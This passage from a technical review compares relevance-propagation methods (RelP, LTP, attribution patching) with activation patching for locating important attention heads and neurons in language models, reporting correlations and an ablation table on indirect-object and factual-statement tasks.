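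Results on real models are more favourable. *RelP* measures how well both estimates correlate with activation patching on 100 prompts for indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. It tests eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, with up to 7 billion parameters. Relevance patching approximates activation patching more accurately than attribution patching does, mainly for the outputs of feed-forward layers and for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. *RelP* again has the same first author as *MambaLRP*.

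Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with activation patching on the same task, using 200 prompts and all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed.

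They also ranked heads and neurons together and removed or kept the highest-ranked ones, setting the rest to zero. Higher totals are better:

| Method | Factual statements (Known 1000) | Indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
| LTP | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Attention heads by activation size | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

LTP leads by a wide margin on factual statements. Its total can exceed 100 because a model without the components that oppose the correct answer may be more confident than the full model. On indirect objects, LTP is barely better than attribution patching, and ranking attention heads by the size of their activations beats both. LTP recovers the right answer there with very few components, but its curve later drops as opposing components return. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this partly to explaining the logit, which misses components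 that work by lowering the scores of competing words.

Their experiment with LTP's weights also bears on whether to hold attention weights constant or split relevance equally. They varied the fraction $p$ of relevance that passes through the values and the linear half of the feed-forward gates. The rest goes through the queries, keys and nonlinear half. At $p = 1$, LTP holds attention weights and gates constant, as CP-LRP does. At $p = 0.5$, it has AttnLRP's proportions. On the factual statements, attributions to input tokens were best for $p$ between 0.5 and 0.7, while attributions to components were best near 0.2. Neither rule is therefore best for both purposes, and explaining individual heads and neurons seems to require sending even more relevance through the queries, keys and nonlinear half than AttnLRP does.
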